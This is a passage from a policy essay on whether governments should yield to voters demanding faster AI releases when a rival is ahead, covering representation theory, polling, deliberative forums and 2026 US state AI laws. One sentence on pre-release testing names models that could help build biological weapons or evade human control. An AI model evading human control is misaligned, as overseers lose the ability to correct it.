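Consent means less when it is based on false information. Americans, for example, heard about a missile gap that did not exist. When voters demand something because of such an estimate, their demand shows only what they would want if the estimate were true. Officials may know the estimate is false but be unable to prove it without exposing their sources.

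People who think officials should follow voters' wishes can reply that the government should publish more evidence instead of ignoring voters, since if it may overrule them because of secret information, it can always claim to have some. This is a good reply when the evidence can be public, as much of the evidence about AI can be. Outsiders can test any model that a rival has released, though not those it keeps private.

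Restraint also protects people who have no vote. Americans can accept a risk for themselves, but not for Brazilians or for children born in 2050. The reply is that these people would also benefit from earlier cures, and nobody has asked them whether they want to wait. But someone born in 2050 loses little if a cure arrives in 2031 instead of 2030, and may lose a great deal if a hasty release in 2030 causes a lasting catastrophe. A Brazilian who is ill in 2030 might still prefer the faster release, because they may not be able to wait another year for a cure.

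Some steps also can't be undone. No later majority can recall a model once its weights are public, which matters because majority rule is easier for the losing side to accept if it can win next time and reverse the decision. Demand for speed may be brief too, as Americans' enthusiasm for more defence spending was around 1980, though Congress can cut a defence budget later.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm, because patients die and a country may never regain a lost lead. Still, a government that waits three months for a test and finds nothing wrong can then allow the release, having lost three months of benefits. One that allows the release first and then finds a serious problem may have no good options left. This argument supports short delays that are likely to reveal something, but it gives little support to a long pause during which nobody learns anything, especially if a rival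 would use the time to overtake.

### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists distinguish between delegates, who do what their voters want, and trustees, who do what they think is best for their voters. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of trustees in 1774, when he told the Bristol voters who had just elected him to Parliament that he owed them his judgement as well as his hard work, and would betray them if he gave it up to follow their opinion. He later supported freer trade with Ireland, which many Bristol merchants opposed, and withdrew from the 1780 election there when he saw he would lose. His voters could therefore punish his independence, although a patron soon found him another seat.

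Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that a representative must use her own judgement to serve her voters' interests, but should not be persistently at odds with what they want. When she goes against their wishes, she owes them a good explanation of why those wishes don't match their interests.

In the imagined year, a minister who insisted on testing would have to say what the tests were meant to find, how long they would take and what result would satisfy her. It would not be enough to say "I have seen the intelligence" or "the public does not understand AI". Pitkin's standard requires the minister to appeal to the interests of the people she represents, so it is harder to apply to risks abroad. For those risks, she would have to make a different argument, that her own voters don't want to endanger foreigners, which may be true.

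The standard also suggests treating decisions that are easy to reverse differently from those that are not. If voters want tax offices to adopt chatbots sooner, or want more public money for AI research, a politician has little reason to resist, because a later government can correct a mistake. She has a much better case for insisting on a short test before a company publishes the weights of its most capable model. Following voters' wishes on the first kind of decision and requiring tests for the second would give most voters much of the speed they asked for.

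### Claiming a demand that polls do not show

Leaders can also claim to be obeying voters who never asked for speed. On 29 September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Two weeks earlier, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that half of 1,502 registered voters polled said AI was moving too fast. Voters in both parties wanted the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future. The poll was for a group launched by Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry had tried to defeat, so its questions may have favoured his side.

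A president could defend such an accord as a trustee, by arguing that the country needs speed whatever voters think. Trump argued this way when he appealed to the race with China. Voters can examine and reject that argument. A leader who says the public demanded speed avoids making it, because he presents himself as following instructions. If a hurried release goes badly, he can also say that voters share the blame.

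A leader can easily support such a claim by choosing the right poll. They could cite Gallup's finding that most Americans want their country to have more advanced AI than others, and leave out that most also chose safety rules over speed. People who favour caution can overstate their support too. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) told policymakers that they would have "a strong public mandate" for new safeguards if they acted decisively. But AI came last among the 13 issues in Gold's poll, and a mandate is weak if few people vote on the issue.

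Low salience also makes it hard for voters to punish false claims about what they want. A voter who knows that a leader has misrepresented her views on AI will probably still vote on prices. In wartime she may have no vote at all, as in Ukraine. Ukrainians can still protest, and *Ukraine's Dual Struggle* (Barbieri, Gumenyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes how demonstrations in mid-2025 successfully opposed legislation that threatened the country's anti-corruption bodies. Elsewhere, when a leader says that the public wants speed, journalists can ask which poll he means, whether it mentioned any drawback, and how many people chose speed when it did.

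### What a government could set up in advance

A majority is hard to resist once it has formed, and rules that politicians invent at that point will look like obstruction. Several policy instruments would work better if they were in place before a majority forms.

An independent body, outside the armed forces and the AI companies, could regularly publish estimates of rivals' progress, with ranges and a record of its past errors. It would need expert staff and some access to secret intelligence, and publishing too much could expose sources. Such a body might have corrected some of the badly wrong figures in the dreadnought and missile scares. But correct figures may not change policy, as Kennedy's missile build-up showed. If the estimates showed that a rival really was ahead, they would strengthen the demand for speed, as they should.

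A legislature can set a law to expire on a fixed date unless it votes to renew it. This takes up legislators' time, leaves companies unsure of the rules and gives lobbyists a regular opportunity. American experience is mixed. Congress let its 1994 ban on many semi-automatic weapons lapse in 2004, although polls showed majority support for it, but repeatedly renewed surveillance powers that it had passed as temporary after the attacks of 2001. The most important choice is which laws should expire. End dates suit emergency exemptions from safety rules better than the rules themselves, because opponents of an expiring rule only have to block a vote, while people who want speed have to win another vote to keep an exemption once the scare is over. Even then, an end date can't reverse a release that has already happened.

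**Outside testing before release.** Independent testers would check whether a new model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or evade human control, and a regulator could block its release until the company fixed the problem. The company would lose time and have to show outsiders an unreleased product. Testers can miss dangers, and there is little evidence yet on how much harm such tests prevent. The polio vaccine is a somewhat encouraging precedent, since experts needed only weeks to agree on better safety tests. A fixed deadline, such as 60 days, would help keep testing in place when voters demand speed, because they would know the longest delay they could face. A few vetted users could also get the model early while testing continues, somewhat like accelerated approval for drugs, though companies may then be slow to finish the tests.

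**Limits that bind only if rivals accept them.** Countries can agree to a limit that takes effect once certain others have joined and inspectors can check compliance. This suits people who would rather nobody had a weapon but don't want to be the only ones without it. News of foreign competition did not reduce Americans' support for limits on military AI. But one country can hold up the rest. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear test explosions needs 44 named countries to ratify it, and 25 years later it had still not taken effect because several had not done so. Most of them stopped testing anyway, so an agreement can influence countries before it binds them, but nobody can rely on that during a scare.

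### What people think after discussing AI

A government could also test whether people still want faster deployment after discussing it. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a representative sample, give its members balanced information, let them talk in small groups and question experts with opposing views, and then survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports that large changes in average opinion are not uncommon. A citizens' assembly is similar, but its members usually write recommendations.

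Several groups of researchers have measured views of AI before and after discussion:

| Discussion | What they measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 2022 | Support for AI in parole decisions, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| United States, 2023 | AI has a positive impact | 50% | 54% |
| Spain, 2023 | AI has a positive impact | 66% | 75% |
| India, 2024 | AI has a positive impact | 71% | 83% |
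| United States, 2025 | AI has a positive impact | 38% | 47% |
| United States, 2025 | Oppose having no rules on using AI glasses in public | 48% | 65% |
| Harvard, 2026 | Median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe | 50% | 70% |

The Norwegian study is the best evidence that discussion itself caused the change. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) asked about using AI to settle refugees, help people on sick leave return to work and decide on parole. Support rose by about 0.9 points on all three, while the study's supplementary material shows almost no change in a control group. But only 207 of the 24,001 people in the original random sample took part, and 61% of participants had higher education, compared with 37% of the full sample.

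Most of the other figures come from forums that Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran with Meta, a company that sells AI products. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers the first, in which 1,545 people in four countries discussed how chatbots should behave. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) adds later forums, bringing the total to ten comparisons in nine countries. The share of participants who saw AI as good for their lives rose in all ten comparisons, by between one and 12 points. Some may have warmed to AI because they tried it, since the share of American participants who had used a chatbot rose from 60% to 71% during the 2023 forum.

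Participants also came to want more rules. In the 2025 forum, 319 Americans discussed glasses that use AI to record and interpret what the wearer sees. Opposition to letting people use them in public without rules rose by 17 points. Up to eight of those points could have come from people who had been undecided, but support also fell, from 36% to 24%.

A separate forum on AI agents, software that acts on a user's behalf, reached a similar position. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that the 503 participants in the United States and India were cautious about using agents for medical and financial tasks, but more open to it if users had to approve the final step. A citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, which the EPFL AI Center helped organise, saw great potential in AI but asked that everyone be free not to use it.

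The Harvard result went the other way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who chose to attend a discussion of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They were already worried, and there was no control group. But newcomers to the subject moved most, with 60% raising their estimate of the risk and none lowering it. Participants hear about practical benefits when the topic is parole software and about extinction when the topic is existential risk, so whoever chooses the topic and writes the briefing has a lot of influence over the result.

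None of these groups discussed whether to release frontier models faster because a rival was ahead. In the imagined year, a government could put that question to a representative sample of the public and give participants the best available estimates of the rival's progress. If most of them still wanted speed, the case for following public demand would be much stronger. If support fell sharply, officials would have part of the explanation that Pitkin says they owe the public for resisting that demand.

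Citizens' assemblies might not persuade people who didn't take part. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* argues that taking part in a discussion probably affects people more than hearing about someone else's. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies and similar processes worldwide, but calls them slow and resource-intensive. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes a cheaper online process that involved more than 1,500 people over two weeks for about $10,000. Two weeks would be quick enough for most scares.

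### What voters will accept

Lundgren and Tallberg's July 2026 study gives the best international evidence on which rules people would accept. In December 2025, each respondent saw nine pairs of hypothetical AI regulations for the workplace, policing or war, and picked one from each pair. The regulations varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they were national or international.

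People chose regulations aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. This gap understates their preference, because both regulations had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. When the aims differed, the figures imply that people chose safety about 60% of the time. That is a clear majority, but much smaller than the one Gallup found among Americans for safety rules over speed. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and not statistically significant in China.

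The study did not measure views on speed or mention a rival, and even the options meant to promote innovation were regulations. On average, people rated every type of regulation above the midpoint of the scale. So voters who came to want faster AI deployment might well accept rules that allow it, and would not necessarily want to abolish regulation.

Voters' trust in government could also matter. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found in a 2023 survey that Americans who trusted their government more were more likely to support slowing or banning advanced AI, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to. Lundgren and Tallberg, however, found no link between trust in government and support for regulating AI. This may be because people need to trust a government more to let it stop a technology than to let it write rules.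 If so, a political scandal could weaken support for a slowdown without making people more enthusiastic about AI.

### Whether the rules of late 2026 would hold

By December 2026, three American states had passed laws on frontier AI, the White House had a voluntary accord, and Britain had proposed an international agreement. The descriptions of the state laws below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, both from 2026.

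| Rule | Main requirements | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits | Starts in January 2027, audits in 2028 |
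| White House accord | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Voluntary |
| Manchester Compact | Human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks | Proposed |

California's law would probably survive if voters wanted faster deployment, because it does little to slow companies down. A company can publish its safety framework and release a model the same day. The law would still be useful, since voters could learn from incident reports what harm faster deployment was causing. New York's law is similar. It covers only companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, so a company in a hurry might prefer to pay. Each law also partly backs up the other, because a framework published for one state is public everywhere. But Congress could override both at once, and supporters of the race argument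 have already asked for federal limits on state AI laws.

The Illinois audits are the strictest of the state requirements and probably the most vulnerable, because legislators have until 2028 to delay them. Colorado's legislature, for example, passed a law in 2024 to protect consumers from discrimination by AI systems. Government Technology reports that legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and that a working group then agreed on a replacement. According to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*, the Trump administration had criticised the law, and critics blamed it for driving technology companies away. Most Americans wanted stricter rules at the time, so companies and officials can weaken a law without public demand for speed.

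Voters would not need to repeal anything to end the White House accord, because it creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, but a company that fell behind a rival could stop cooperating and say that the public wanted it to hurry. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding. Even then, audits would be a check on public demand for speed only if a bad result could delay a release.

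The Manchester Compact is the only one of the five that could remove a reason for wanting speed, because voters who fear a rival have less cause to hurry if the rival accepts the same limits. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed it on 30 November and plans to pursue it during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Until other countries accept it, it would restrain no one, and a British government facing impatient voters could quietly drop it. Participation by the United States and China matters most, but their publics are the least interested in international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg found that the British preferred international regulation of AI to national, but Americans had no clear preference and the Chinese preferred national rules. Across the seven countries, people favoured international rules most for AI in war, so military AI may be the easiest place for Britain to start.
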